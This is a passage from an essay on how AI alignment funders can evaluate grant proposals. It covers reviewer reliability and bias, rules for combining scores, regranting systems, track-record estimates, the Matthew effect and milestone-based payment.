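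Both analyses cover only funded projects, so they can't show how well reviewers reject bad ones. Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, add that the few projects funded despite worse scores were not typical of proposals with such scores, and that the NIH negotiated improvements after the review. Reviewers seem to agree more about weak proposals. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether a proposal deserved funding 81–82% of the time for the poorer proposals and 33–35% for the best. Some of that gap is due to chance, since two people who each reject most proposals will often reject the same ones.

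Citations are also a poor measure for an alignment funder. Papers on a popular agenda like A get more citations because more people work on it, whether or not it reduces any risk.

### Why reviewers disagree

Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, copied the NIH's procedure and had 43 reviewers assess the same 25 applications. They found no agreement about quality, and the outcome seemed to depend more on who read an application than on what it proposed. Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, reports that each reviewer was self-consistent but had a different way of turning a number of weaknesses into a score.

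Reviewers appear to agree less when all the applications are good. One measure of their agreement is reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the applications. *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review* notes that several studies that found low reliability used a narrow range of applications, such as the top 18%, and that reliability was higher across the full range.

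*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study, covers 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. Average reliability was between 0.50 and 0.65, below the 0.75 that researchers usually call good. Stable habits of individual reviewers accounted for only 3% of the variation in disagreement, so a funder that corrects for harsh and lenient scorers will gain little. Reviewers chosen for their expertise disagreed slightly more than ordinary panel members, although Hesselberg and colleagues had predicted the opposite.

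More reviewers would help. If one reviewer's score has reliability *r*, the average of *n* independent scores has reliability

*n* × *r* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

In earlier studies, a single reviewer's score had a reliability of between 0.17 and 0.37, so funders would need to average the scores of 6 to 15 reviewers to reach 0.75. The 800 applications to AISI's Alignment Project would then need 4,800 to 12,000 reviews. Because the field is short of evaluators, funders could start with two reviewers per proposal and add more only for proposals near the cut-off. But averaging reduces only the errors that differ between reviewers, and reviewers may share some errors.

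### Unfamiliar ideas and harsh specialists

One shared error may be a distrust of novelty. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues ran an experiment within a real grant competition at an American medical school. They randomly assigned 15 of the 150 proposals to each of 142 researchers, which produced 2,130 scores. Reviewers did not know who had written the proposals or who else was scoring them.

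Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals, although a little novelty helped. In an earlier analysis of the same competition, proposals one standard deviation more novel ranked 4.5 percentile points lower, and doubts about feasibility explained less than half of the penalty. Reviewers may have been right to penalize high novelty. Boudreau and colleagues could randomly assign reviewers but not novelty, so they can't rule out that very novel proposals are worse on average.

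Reviewers were also harsher on work close to their own field. Differences in closeness accounted for 1.1 points on a ten-point scale, and using only the closest experts' scores would have moved proposals by more than 30 places in the ranking on average. Boudreau and colleagues think specialists see more of the flaws.

For a neglected approach, these effects partly offset each other. Everyone may mark Team C down for novelty, but few people know its theory well enough to find the weak step. Team A's reviewers will mostly have watched similar methods fail. A 6 from a specialist may therefore be stronger evidence for a proposal than a 6 from an outsider. The funder could have one specialist and one outsider read each proposal, then compare scores only within each type of reviewer.

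Discussion can make reviewers more conservative. Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021), in *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, ran experiments in two medical competitions, with 369 reviewers and 97 proposals. After giving a score, each reviewer saw scores from others, which the experimenters had varied to be higher or lower, and could then revise their own. Reviewers lowered their scores more after seeing lower ones than they raised them after seeing higher ones. Their comments suggest that seeing low scores led them to look for more weaknesses.

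The experiments don't show which scores were more accurate, and a pull towards criticism could be useful when applicants exaggerate. If one reviewer discovers that Team A left out its failed runs, the others should change their minds. The funder can get that benefit without the herd effect by having reviewers share the facts they find but keep their scores private until everyone has submitted one.

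### Four ways to combine three scores

Suppose three reviewers give Team C scores of 9, 3 and 3 out of 10, and give Team A 6, 6 and 6. The mean and the median both put A first. A funder that wants to back disputed ideas could add a bonus for disagreement. For example, adding half the standard deviation of each team's scores to its mean puts C ahead. The funder could also give each reviewer a "golden ticket", the right to fund one proposal whatever the others think. The Villum Foundation in Denmark has used golden tickets in a programme for unconventional research.

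The table also shows what happens if A's exaggeration greatly impresses one reviewer, or if one reviewer is a rival who marks A down. All the scores are invented. For the golden ticket, the table gives the highest score, assuming reviewers use their tickets on their favourites.

| Rule | C: 9, 3, 3 | A: 6, 6, 6 | A dazzles one reviewer: 9, 6, 6 | A rival marks A down: 6, 6, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
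| Mean | 5 | 6 | 7 | 4.3 |
| Median | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Mean plus half the standard deviation | 6.4 | 6 | 7.7 | 5.5 |
| Golden ticket | 9 | 6 | 9 | 6 |

*Choose Your Moments* (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, 2023) connects the habit of averaging scores with the complaint that science agencies are too cautious, because novel ideas seldom get consistently high ratings. Using the median lowers C's score even more, since it completely ignores the one enthusiastic reviewer. Its advantage is that a single gullible or hostile reviewer can't move A's score.

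The golden ticket is the easiest rule for an exaggerating applicant to exploit. If each reviewer has an independent 10% chance of falling for a claim, at least one of three will fall for it 27% of the time, but a majority will only 3% of the time. With ten reviewers, the chance that at least one falls for it is 65%. Giving each reviewer only one ticket limits the damage, because they have to prefer the exaggerated proposal to everything else they have read. The funder can also ask ticket holders to sign their choice, and can have somebody check the main facts before it pays.

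Adding a bonus for disagreement to the mean score rewards a proposal more for impressing one reviewer than the mean alone would. If the bonus is too large, a lower score from one reviewer can raise the combined score. With a bonus of one standard deviation, for example, scores of 9, 9 and 3 give a combined score of 9.8, but 9, 9 and 1 give 10.1. With *n* reviewers, keeping the bonus below 1/√(*n* − 1) standard deviations, or about 0.7 for three reviewers, prevents this.

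There is also little evidence that disagreement among reviewers is a sign of quality. *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* looked at 227 funded biomedical applications and found no link between reviewer disagreement and citations. However, the funder had chosen those 227 from 2,063 by their average scores, so it had probably already rejected most proposals that badly split a panel.

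Asking why C got a 9 makes more sense than automatically rewarding the spread. The score may have come from the only reviewer who could follow the proof, or from a friend of the team. If A's exaggeration adds a point to every reviewer's score, it adds a point under all four rules, so no way of combining scores can replace checking the claims.

AI models can produce extra scores cheaply, but scores from the same model are not independent. Applicants can also use that model to rewrite a proposal until its score rises. Before relying on such scores, a funder could write a cautious and a confident version of some old proposals, keeping the facts identical, and check whether the model scores the confident versions higher. The same test would work on human reviewers. It is safer to use the model for tasks whose results a person can verify, such as listing all the claims in a proposal that have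 no evidence attached.

### Separate budgets and shared bills

In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-process, each evaluator estimates how much good successive amounts of money would do at each organisation, and software works out the grants from these separate valuations rather than from a combined score. Lightcone Commons uses a similar system. Each evaluator writes a funding order, which ranks projects and sets how much each should get before the next becomes a better use of money. Funders can follow one or more evaluators, choose projects themselves, or do both.

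When two participants want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their total budgets. Suppose evaluator X directs $3 million and evaluator Y directs $1 million (invented figures), and both put Team C first. X thinks C should get $1 million, while Y would give it everything. X pays $750,000 of the first million and Y pays $250,000. Y then adds its remaining $750,000, so C gets $1.75 million. X can't stop this, because Oliver Habryka, who runs the platform, deliberately gave participants no way to block each other's grants.

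One convinced evaluator is therefore enough to fund a proposal, as with a golden ticket, but the evaluator's budget limits the size of the grant. This suits neglected approaches, provided somebody reads the proposal. The S-process requires evaluators to at least skim every application, but Lightcone Commons lets them keep to their own areas, so a proposal like C's could fall outside all of those areas and go unread.

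Splitting the cost of a grant also tempts evaluators to hide which teams they want to fund. Suppose two evaluators with $1 million each think Team A should get $1 million. If both say so, each pays half. If one leaves A off the list, the other pays the full amount, and the one who left it off still has $1 million for a favourite that nobody else would support. The rules don't prevent this. An evaluator who has worked in both systems writes in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that the Survival and Flourishing Fund has relied on people agreeing not to game the process and on shutting out those who try, and that the new platform will need both too.

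Evaluators at Lightcone Commons normally receive 2% of the money they direct, or $20,000 per million, whether or not the project succeeds. To earn more, they have to persuade funders to trust them with more money, which gives them a reason to oversell their own judgment, much as applicants oversell their projects. The main safeguard is openness, since all funders and evaluators can see funding orders by default, and funders can look at records of the evaluators' debates. Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* presents these records as a way to learn how far to trust each evaluator. However, debates mostly show who argues well, so funders should also ask evaluators for dated predictions.

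Choosing evaluators takes much less time than choosing projects. Habryka suggests about 10 hours for a funder who doesn't yet know the evaluators and about 50 for one who wants to pick grants directly. Evaluators need at least 40 to 50 hours to start and 20 to 30 in each quarterly round.

### Regrantors

A regrantor can give away part of a funder's money without asking a committee. Manifund has regrantors, and funders at Lightcone Commons can appoint "direct grantors", who can pay a project immediately. If a direct grantor gives a team $10,000 and the next round also awards the team money, the first $10,000 of the award goes back into the grantor's budget. Habryka also encourages funders to refill part of the budget when a project narrowly misses an award.

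This helps projects that can't wait three months, but it gives grantors a reason to fund what they think the evaluators will like. A grantor who backs Team C has less to give next time if every evaluator passes it over. A funder that appoints regrantors to find neglected approaches should therefore refill part of their budgets whatever the evaluators decide. Applicants can also try one regrantor after another until somebody believes them, so regrantors need a shared record of whom they turned down and why.

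### Written rubrics and staff judgment

Coefficient Giving relies mainly on its staff's judgment. 80,000 Hours notes that the outside experts grantmakers consult don't always agree, so grantmakers have to decide whom to trust. It also describes a grantmaker who looks for whatever information would lead to a "no" the fastest. This is an efficient way to get through 500 proposals, but a grantmaker can usually find more reasons to quickly reject an unfamiliar agenda than a familiar one.

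Critics object that the large AI safety funders have no written rubric, meaning a list of criteria with points for each. One critic, who ran homelessness grant competitions for five years and is mainly concerned with AI governance, describes rubrics that gave up to eight points for providing as many apartments as promised and up to three for enrolling clients in health insurance. This critic thinks that without written criteria, grantmakers may fund whatever appeals to them, and applicants never learn what the funder wanted. The critic would still let staff overrule the points if they explained why in writing.

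The case for judgment is that progress in alignment is harder to count than apartments. A rubric with points for publications and a detailed timetable would favour Team A over Team C, and any applicant could have an AI model write a proposal to fit it. Habryka dislikes the rubric behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund's AI tools for evaluators and plans to replace the tools with more flexible ones. Hesselberg and colleagues expect clearer criteria and more structured reviews to make scores only slightly more reliable.

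A short rubric could still make exaggeration less rewarding if reviewers base its points on evidence, such as a replicated result from Team A or a checked proof from Team C. The grantmaker can then judge how much the work would matter if it succeeded, and write down the reasons.

### Rivals, friends and former colleagues

In a field as small as alignment, the people best able to judge a proposal have often worked with the applicant or compete with them. *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017) studied this problem on NIH committees by looking at reviewers who had cited an applicant's work. These reviewers were better at telling strong projects from weak ones in their own area, but were also biased towards that area. The benefit was slightly larger than the harm. Excluding such reviewers would lower the average quality of funded projects by about 3%, according to the American Economic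 Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017).

The NIH reviewers in Li's study favoured work close to their own, but the specialists in the medical school experiment were harsher on it. A likely reason is that the NIH reviewers knew whose applications they were reading and discussed them together, while the specialists scored anonymous proposals alone. Alignment funders can't rely on anonymity to make reviewers as harsh, because anyone who knows the field will recognise an agenda that only one team pursues.

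Turning away every applicant who has a connection to a reviewer can exclude good proposals. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), the announcement of a blogger's grant programme that funded 42 of 654 applications, says that the programme passed over some great ideas because of complicated conflicts of interest. A better approach is to have the connected expert answer factual questions in writing, such as whether an earlier attempt failed, and have someone without a stake give the score. In an early round, members of the Long-Term Future Fund abstained from voting on applications from people they were connected to, and then discussed every proposal that had at least one supporter.

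Funders can have conflicts of interest too. OpenAI, which does its own alignment research, provided about a fifth of the money for the Alignment Project's first round. OpenAI states in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money went to projects experts had already reviewed and did not influence the selection. The programme covers subjects such as cryptography, game theory and complexity theory, and the UK AI Security Institute received applications from 42 countries. This breadth makes it easier to find reviewers with no ties to an applicant, but a cryptographer may not know whether a sound result would matter for alignment.

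Reviewers may also inflate the scores of every application in an agenda to win it a larger share of the budget. Carnehl and colleagues describe how the NIH's institutes and the European Research Council responded by funding the same share of applications in every panel, so that a panel gains nothing by raising all its scores. But people apply more readily in fields where reviewing is erratic, and those fields then receive more money. The method also doesn't work for Team C, because it may be the only applicant of its kind.

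### Letting applicants choose without helping themselves

Another answer to the shortage of reviewers is to have applicants judge each other. The NSF tried this in a pilot in 2014, and the Gemini Observatory has used it to allocate time on its telescope in Hawaii. The danger is that applicants can improve their own chances by marking down their rivals. Economists call a procedure impartial if nobody's vote can affect their own chance of winning. A simple version, which Carnehl and colleagues describe, works like this:

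1. The funder divides the applicants at random into two groups and sets aside half the money for each.
2. The first group scores the second group's proposals, and these scores alone decide who wins in the second group.
3. The second group does the same for the first.

A funder with 40 teams competing for eight grants can split them into two groups and have each group choose four winners from the other. A team gains nothing by marking down a good proposal, because it isn't competing with anyone it scores. But if six of the best eight teams happen to land in the same group, two of them will miss out.

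For a single grant, a more complex procedure that uses more than two groups guarantees that the winner has at least half as many approvals as the most popular applicant. No impartial procedure can guarantee a larger share.

All this assumes that applicants care only about their own grants. Alignment researchers also care about their agendas, and a team might support another team working on the same agenda because its success would bring money and recruits to both. The funder could group teams by agenda and have each group review only other agendas, but it would then lose the specialists most likely to notice an agenda's flaws. It could still ask one of them to check the agenda's claims and report the facts, without giving them a vote.

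## Giving weight to an applicant's track record

A funder can judge applicants by their past work as well as their proposals. Past results are harder to inflate than promises because outsiders can check them. Team A can write "60%" in a proposal without penalty, but if it falsely claims that another team reproduced its last finding, the funder can find out. Hazell lists judging whether a particular team will successfully carry out its plan as a skill of a good grantmaker, separate from judging the plan itself.

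Applicants can still make their records look better by choosing which projects to list. A team that tried fifteen projects and succeeded in three may list only five, including the three successes. The funder should ask for a list of every project the team started in a fixed period, such as the past five years, and check it with former colleagues and earlier funders.

### Shrinking a short record

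Most alignment teams have finished only a few projects, so luck has a large effect on their success rates. The funder can shrink these rates towards an average, as it does with claimed chances. If it expects 2 successes in 10 comparable projects (an invented figure), it adds those to the team's own results:

estimated chance = (2 + team's successes) / (10 + team's projects)

A team with three successes in five projects gets 5/15, or 33%. A team with one success in one project gets 3/11, or 27%, despite its perfect record, because a single project is weak evidence. A newcomer gets 20%. The team that hid ten failures would also get 33% based on the projects it reported, but its full record of three successes in fifteen projects gives 5/25, or 20%, the same as a newcomer.

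BeerAdvocate's ten extra average reviews work the same way. The funder should base the weight it gives the average, ten in this case, on how much teams differ in ability, not on how many old projects it has on file. If teams hardly differ, a good record is mostly luck and the average should get more weight. The table keeps the average at 20% and varies the weight. It assumes true success rates follow a beta distribution, a standard curve for quantities between 0 and 1.

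| Weight of the average, in projects | Standard deviation of teams' true success rates | 3 successes in 5 | 1 in 1 | 0 in 5 | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18 points | 42% | 36% | 9% | 20% |
| 10 | 12 points | 33% | 27% | 13% | 20% |
| 40 | 6 points | 24% | 22% | 18% | 20% |

The formula also assumes that the projects were equally difficult. Three successes in five is an ordinary result if projects of that kind succeed 60% of the time. A funder that ignores difficulty will reward teams for avoiding hard problems, so it should compare each past project's outcome with the usual success rate for similar projects.

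### When an outstanding record is a warning

Under this formula, a higher success rate over the same number of projects always gives a higher estimate. But Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu showed in 2012 that the best performers can be less able, on average, than those just below them. *A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) explains the model, in which results depend on ability and on how strongly early success leads to more success. When that feedback is strong, a lucky start can take someone of modest ability to the top, while slightly less spectacular results are more likely to be due to ability.

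Among 8,297 pop acts in the American singles chart between 1980 and 2008, those that had peaked between 22 and 30 had the best prospects for their next single. Acts that had reached the top 20 could expect their next single to peak at only around 40 to 45. Research careers may not follow the same curve, but they have similar feedback, because a well-known result attracts money, collaborators and attention that help produce the next one.

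Unreliable measurement can have the same effect. Suppose half of all teams' scores come from careful tests and half from noisy ones, and the funder can't tell which are which. True quality averages 50 points with a standard deviation of 10. The errors have a standard deviation of 5 points in careful tests and 30 in noisy ones (all figures invented).

| Team's score | Chance that the test was careful | Best estimate of true quality |
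|---|---|---|
| 60 | 67% | 55.7 |
| 70 | 41% | 57.8 |
| 80 | 11% | 55.3 |
| 90 | 1% | 54.3 |

Careful tests almost never produce a score of 90, so a team with that score probably had a noisy test and a lot of luck. The funder should expect less from that team than from one that scored 70. But if the funder finds that the 90 came from a careful test, it should raise its estimate to 82. The most impressive records are therefore the most worth checking. If Team A reports that its last method caught 99% of planted errors when similar methods catch 70%, the funder should first find out whether the test cases leaked into the training data.

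Repeatedly renewing only the top performers doesn't necessarily solve this. *When More Selection is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens) shows that the average skill of those who survive repeated selection can rise and then fall. This can happen when luck carries over from one round to the next and is occasionally extreme, because the last survivors are then mostly the luckiest.

### Funding again only those who delivered

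Giving weight to a track record also affects how people behave once they have the money. *Procuring Knowledge* (Maurer and Scotchmer, 2003) argues that grants can work even though researchers are free to take the money and "go to the beach", because researchers want further grants. In its model, the funder gives a grant to every first-time applicant, and afterwards funds only people who delivered on their earlier grants.

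Let *v* be the value of a grant to the researcher, *k* the cost of the effort it takes to do the work, and *r* the rate at which the researcher discounts the future. In each later period, the researcher has a chance *q* of having another idea worth funding. Doing the work costs *k* now but keeps future grants available, each worth *v* − *k* after the effort. Today's value of all those grants is *q* × (*v* − *k*) / *r*. The researcher does the work if this is at least *k*, which means:

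*q* ≥ *r* × *k* / (*v* − *k*)

Researchers who expect to have plenty of ideas will deliver, and the others will take one grant and drop out. The rule therefore sorts applicants by how productive they expect to be, without the funder having to trust their claims.

The sorting depends heavily on the discount rate. If a grant is worth 1 and the effort costs 0.4, then at a discount rate of 0.1 researchers deliver when their chance of another fundable idea is at least 7%. The minimum chance rises to 20% at a rate of 0.3 and 67% at a rate of 1. Above a rate of 1.5, nobody delivers for the sake of future grants.

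A rate of 1 describes someone who sees an even chance each year that grants will stop mattering to them. That would be absurdly high in most fields, but an alignment researcher might believe it because they expect transformative AI soon or because they could take a job at an AI company. Applicants who expect little time for future grants have less reason to protect their reputations. This incentive may be weakest among those who consider the problem most urgent, although many of them would do the work anyway because they care about the result.

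Larger grants strengthen the incentive. If the grant is worth 2 and the effort still costs 0.4, the threshold at a discount rate of 1 falls from 67% to 25%. But Maurer and Scotchmer point out that a funder that can't tell researchers apart has to raise the payment for all of them, including those who would have delivered for less.

Carnehl and colleagues note that the threat of losing future funding is also weaker if researchers can go to another funder or seldom need grants, and that funders can't perfectly observe whether someone worked. To deal with researchers switching funders, alignment funders could tell one another whether grantees did the agreed work. They would need to let grantees see and respond to these reports, because in such a small field one unfair report could end a career.

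Another assumption of the model is that anyone who does the work produces a result. Maurer and Scotchmer acknowledge that if honest researchers can fail by mistake, the funder has to look at their history of successes as well. A funder that treated every failed agenda as a failure to deliver would stop funding almost all long shots like Team C. Funders should instead count a grant as delivered if the team did the work it agreed to and reported what happened.

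Funders also can't afford to support every first-time applicant. Even at the Alignment Project's minimum of £50,000 each, 800 applicants would have cost £40 million, well above the £27 million it awarded. Funders therefore need to screen applicants somewhat before the first grant, and first grants have to be small.

### How early grants lead to later ones

Many CVs list previous grants as achievements, but winning a grant can make the next one easier to get even if the applicant's research is no better than that of their competitors. Sociologists call this the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which more is given to those who already have plenty.

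*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compared Dutch researchers whose review scores fell just above the cut-off for a €250,000 early-career grant with those whose scores fell just below it.

| Later outcome | Just above the cut-off | Just below |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 59% | 40% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 26% | 10% |
| Was a full professor by 2018 | 28% | 19% |

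Excluding the first grant, the narrow winners received more than twice as much funding over eight years as the narrow losers, a difference of about €180,000. But Bol and colleagues found no sign that winning had increased the winners' publications or citations.

Part of the gap arose because narrow losers applied less often. Among those who applied for a mid-career grant, 44% of the narrow winners succeeded (26/59) and 25% of the narrow losers (10/40). If the losers had applied as often as the winners and kept their 25% success rate, about 15% would have won a grant instead of 10%. On this calculation, application rates explain about a third of the gap, or half if we use the winners' success rate instead. The rest could be because the first grant impressed reviewers or gave winners time to write better proposals.

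The Dutch effect may be unusually large. Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025) examined 109,624 applications to six funders in Europe and North America. Among applicants near the cut-off, 20% of early winners later received another grant, compared with 18% of early losers. Previous winners applied more often but did not clearly get better review scores, so reviewers' bias towards past winners does not seem to be the main cause of the gap.

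The grants themselves seem to add little measurable output. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* (Stavropoulou and Viney, 2026) cites a 2011 study by Jacob and Lefgren, which found that an NIH grant of roughly $1.7 million led to only one additional publication over five years. Jacob and Lefgren attributed this to rejected applicants often finding money elsewhere. Stavropoulou and Viney compared 408 winners of early-career awards from Britain's Medical Research Council with 406 unsuccessful finalists, adjusting for differences between the groups. The winners later attracted more research income but had no detectable advantage in publications or citations overall. Women who won were cited more than women who didn't, but there was no such difference among men.

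Some researchers have suggested that an early rejection helps scientists in their later work. Wang, Jones and Wang (2019) compared junior NIH applicants who narrowly won funding with those who narrowly missed it. A near miss raised the chance of permanently disappearing from the NIH system by more than 10 percentage points. Of the papers by near-miss applicants who remained, 16.1% were among the most cited in their field, compared with 13.3% for the narrow winners. Wang and colleagues tried to correct for the people who had left and still found an advantage for the near-miss group.

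Traag and colleagues found a similar advantage but doubt that rejection causes it. Rejected researchers may apply again mainly when their work is going well, which would make those who reapply look better than rejected researchers as a whole. A reviewer of the journal version, *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, noted that the result seemed to come from only one of the six funders, Austria's.

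An alignment funder should not count past grants as successes or past rejections as failures. It should also judge each team's results against the money it had. A finding that cost $100,000 is better evidence of ability than a similar finding that cost $5 million.

### Funding people or projects

If records are more trustworthy than promises, a funder could stop asking for project plans and support good researchers for several years. The researchers would have less reason to exaggerate a plan's prospects, and could drop an idea as soon as it looked bad. Carnehl and colleagues describe a model by Aghion and colleagues in which scientists accept lower pay in return for freedom. In the model, it is better to give scientists that freedom in the early stages of research, when its commercial value is most uncertain, even though some will pursue other directions. The best-known evidence for funding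 people is a study of Howard Hughes Medical Institute investigators, but it tests long and forgiving grants as much as the choice of people.

But the NIH panels found useful information in proposals that wasn't in the CVs. Changing research direction is also a bigger risk in alignment. A researcher whose interests shift from controlling AI models to making them more capable could produce excellent science that increases the danger the funder wanted to reduce. And if funders chose people entirely by their records, applicants would exaggerate their part in joint work instead of their plans.

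Funding people rather than specific projects makes most sense for the few alignment researchers with long records that outsiders have checked. The funder can let these researchers choose their projects but require the work to stay within alignment. For everyone else, the funder needs a plan to judge, because three or four past projects are too little evidence for a $5 million decision.

### What to count in alignment

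A useful track record shows whether a team judges its own work well, reports it honestly and produces results that hold up. The following evidence helps answer those questions, though applicants could game all of it once they know it counts.

| Evidence | What it indicates | How a team could game it | What the funder can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate forecasts with dates and probabilities | The team knows how likely its own work is to succeed | Predict only easy events | Choose some of the questions |
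| Published negative results | The team reports what it finds | Publish trivial failures | Ask which decision the result changed |
| Findings that others reproduced | The results are real | Have friends repeat the work | Pay an independent team |
| Projects stopped in time | The team responds to evidence | Give up on anything difficult | Ask what result led it to stop, and when |

Google DeepMind's interpretability team published its disappointing results with sparse autoencoders and cut back that research. A funder that looked only at successes would count this as a failure, although other teams could use the results to avoid wasting money. Cutting back isn't always right, though, and Anthropic did find a use for the same tools, so the funder should judge whether the decision was reasonable given the evidence at the time.

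Citations are much less useful, partly because they favour popular agendas like Team A's. Carnehl and colleagues warn that researchers can be pushed towards fields where papers are cited more, because citations matter for promotion, and that journals are biased against null results. In an exploratory survey of academics, Liu and Tsay found that papers with more citations sometimes got fewer votes for impact, particularly among moderately highly cited papers in management. Their explanation is that a famous author or a fashionable topic can give a mediocre paper an early lead in citations, which then grows.

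Fame partly reflects timing and self-promotion. A job at a leading AI company shows that an applicant passed a demanding hiring process, but the applicant may have had excellent colleagues, access to unreleased models and far more computing power than a grant would buy. The funder should ask what the applicant contributed and whether the work could continue without those advantages.

### Separating the person from the agenda

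A team's skill doesn't determine whether its theory is good, so the funder should separately estimate the chance that the team will do the work well and the chance that the agenda will succeed if it does. If the agenda can succeed only when the team does the work well, the overall chance is the product of the two.

The neutral estimates started at 20% for Team A and 5% for Team C. Suppose, for illustration, that A has an 80% chance of doing the work well, and that its agenda would then have a 25% chance of success (80% × 25% = 20%). For C, suppose those chances are 50% and 10% (50% × 10% = 5%). If a researcher with an excellent record in experimental work joined C and raised its chance of doing the work well to 80%, C's overall chance would rise to 8%. The researcher's fame is no reason to raise the 10%, because that figure depends on whether the theory is right.

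When a project fails, the funder should consider whether the fault lay with the agenda or the team. If five competent teams have tried an agenda and failed, the funder should lower its estimate of the agenda's chances while keeping a good opinion of the teams. If one team failed because it never ran the experiments, the funder has learned about the team and almost nothing about the agenda. A funder that counts both kinds of failure in one success rate will punish people for testing risky ideas and may abandon ideas that nobody has properly tested.

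The distinction also limits how much a long record can count. One correct or mistaken assumption may have decided the results of all five projects on the same agenda, so they are not five independent tests of a team's ability. If the team succeeded in three of them, that is weaker evidence about how it would do on a different agenda than the 33% estimate suggests.

### The cost to newcomers and neglected agendas

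If the funder funds only teams with an estimated chance of success of at least 25%, it accepts the team with three successes in five projects and rejects a newcomer at 20%. The newcomer then never gets to build a record. Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving, whom Hazell quotes, says many of the organization's most important grantees "didn't start off looking that way at all".

Small first grants are the most direct remedy. When Maurer and Scotchmer wrote, NASA's Institute for Advanced Concepts gave up to $75,000 to explore a new idea in space propulsion and then up to $500,000 to test it further. NASA chose one idea, magnetic sails that would ride the solar wind, for further development, but critics said that another violated known laws of physics. Funders who make small first grants still need a competent check of the basic science.

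The funder with $10 million could spend $1 million on twenty first grants of $50,000 each. Under the formula above, a newcomer who succeeds moves from 20% to 27%, passing the 25% threshold, while one who fails drops to 18%. This approach works only if the small project fairly tests the ability the larger one requires. For a team like C, a suitable test might be proving a lemma or showing precisely why an existing proof fails.

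The funder can also cap the weight of a long record. A team with 12 successes in 20 projects would normally get 14/30, or 47%. If the funder counts no more than five projects at the same success rate, the team gets 33%. The cap discards information, so the funder will underrate the established team whenever it really is better. The cap makes most sense when the older projects involved much weaker AI models or when the team's early successes brought it money that others never had.

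Asking teams to list every failed project gives them a reason to hide failures, so the funder should reward candour separately. It can keep one record of a team's successes and another of its conduct, meaning whether it did the work and reported it promptly. A disclosed failure hurts the team's success record but improves its conduct record, and only the conduct record decides whether the team may apply again. A failure that the funder discovers later counts against the team in both.

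Rejected newcomers also need a reason to apply again. Bol and colleagues suggest telling unsuccessful applicants how close they came to the cut-off, which costs almost nothing. *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science*, RoRI's summary of its own research by Traag and colleagues, also recommends temporary funding for people who narrowly miss out.

Neglected agendas have a further disadvantage, because there may be nobody else working on them closely enough to reproduce a result. The funder should count how many of the findings that someone tried to reproduce held up, and treat the rest as unknown.

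## Paying in stages against milestones

Even a funder with good reviewers and careful records will back many projects that don't work. It can lose less money on them by splitting each grant into separate payments, called tranches, and checking before each later payment that the team has reached a milestone, a result they agreed on in advance. Checks before the award reveal at most what the applicant already knows, while the first tranche pays for research that produces new evidence about whether the idea works.

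### The value of being able to stop

Suppose a project costs $4 million and has a 10% chance of producing a result worth $60 million. A funder that pays everything at once gets $6 million of value on average, a net gain of $2 million.

Now suppose the funder pays $1 million for a first test, and the other $3 million only if the project passes. Call a project good if it would succeed with full funding, and bad if it wouldn't. If good projects pass 90% of the time and bad ones 20%, then out of 100 such projects, 9 of the 10 good ones and 18 of the 90 bad ones pass. That makes 27, and one in three of them succeeds. The average net gain, in millions of dollars, is

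0.09 × 60 − 1 − 0.27 × 3 = 3.59

The funder loses one good project in ten, but saves $3 million on each of the 73 projects that miss the milestone.

| Situation | Good projects that pass | Bad projects that pass | Chance of success after a pass | Net gain ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funder pays everything at once | no test | no test | no test | 2.00 |
| Informative test, funder stops after a miss | 90% | 20% | 33% | 3.59 |
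| Teams game the test, funder stops after a miss | 90% | 80% | 11% | 1.97 |
| Theoretical work, funder stops after a miss | 40% | 20% | 18% | 0.74 |
| Theoretical work, funder may continue after a miss | 40% | 20% | 18% | 2.00 |

If teams learn to game the test so that 80% of bad projects pass, paying in stages is slightly worse than paying at once, because the funder spends almost as much and still loses a few good projects.

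After the test, the funder should continue if the chance of success is above 5%, the point at which the expected value equals the remaining cost (3/60). The first $1 million has already been spent, whatever the funder decides. When the test is informative, a miss lowers the chance to 1.4%, so the funder should stop.

Good theoretical work might pass only 40% of the time, because a sound theory can take longer to produce a result than the schedule allows. A miss then leaves a 7.7% chance, which is still worth $3 million. Stopping funding after every miss ends six in ten good projects. A funder that is free to continue keeps the original $2 million gain, but the test doesn't help because the funder pays the full amount whatever the result.

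With these figures, stopping after a missed milestone makes sense only if good projects meet the milestone more than about 62% of the time. The funder should therefore ask how often a good theoretical project would meet a schedule like Team A's before giving one to Team C.

The test also has to come early. If the team needed $3 million to reach it, the net gain would fall from $3.59 million to $2.13 million, because little money would be left to save.

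### Leaving room for early failure

Researchers choose what to work on with the milestone in mind. Manso (2011), in *Motivating Innovation*, models a person who has two periods of work and can use either a familiar method or a new one. The new method looks worse at first. If it succeeds once it will look better than the familiar one, and if it fails the person can switch back. Let *p* be the familiar method's chance of success and *q* the new method's chance after one success. The new method is worth trying if its initial chance is at least

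*p* / (1 + *q* − *p*)

For example, if *p* is 50% and *q* is 80%, the new method is worth trying as long as its chance of success is above about 38%. The person accepts a worse chance now in return for information that will be useful later.

Someone who loses their funding after one failure has little reason to accept that trade. Manso finds that the best contract for encouraging innovation tolerates or even rewards early failure, and pays well for long-term success. A person who fails early and succeeds late should earn more than one who does the reverse. The threat of termination discourages slacking but also pushes people towards conventional methods.

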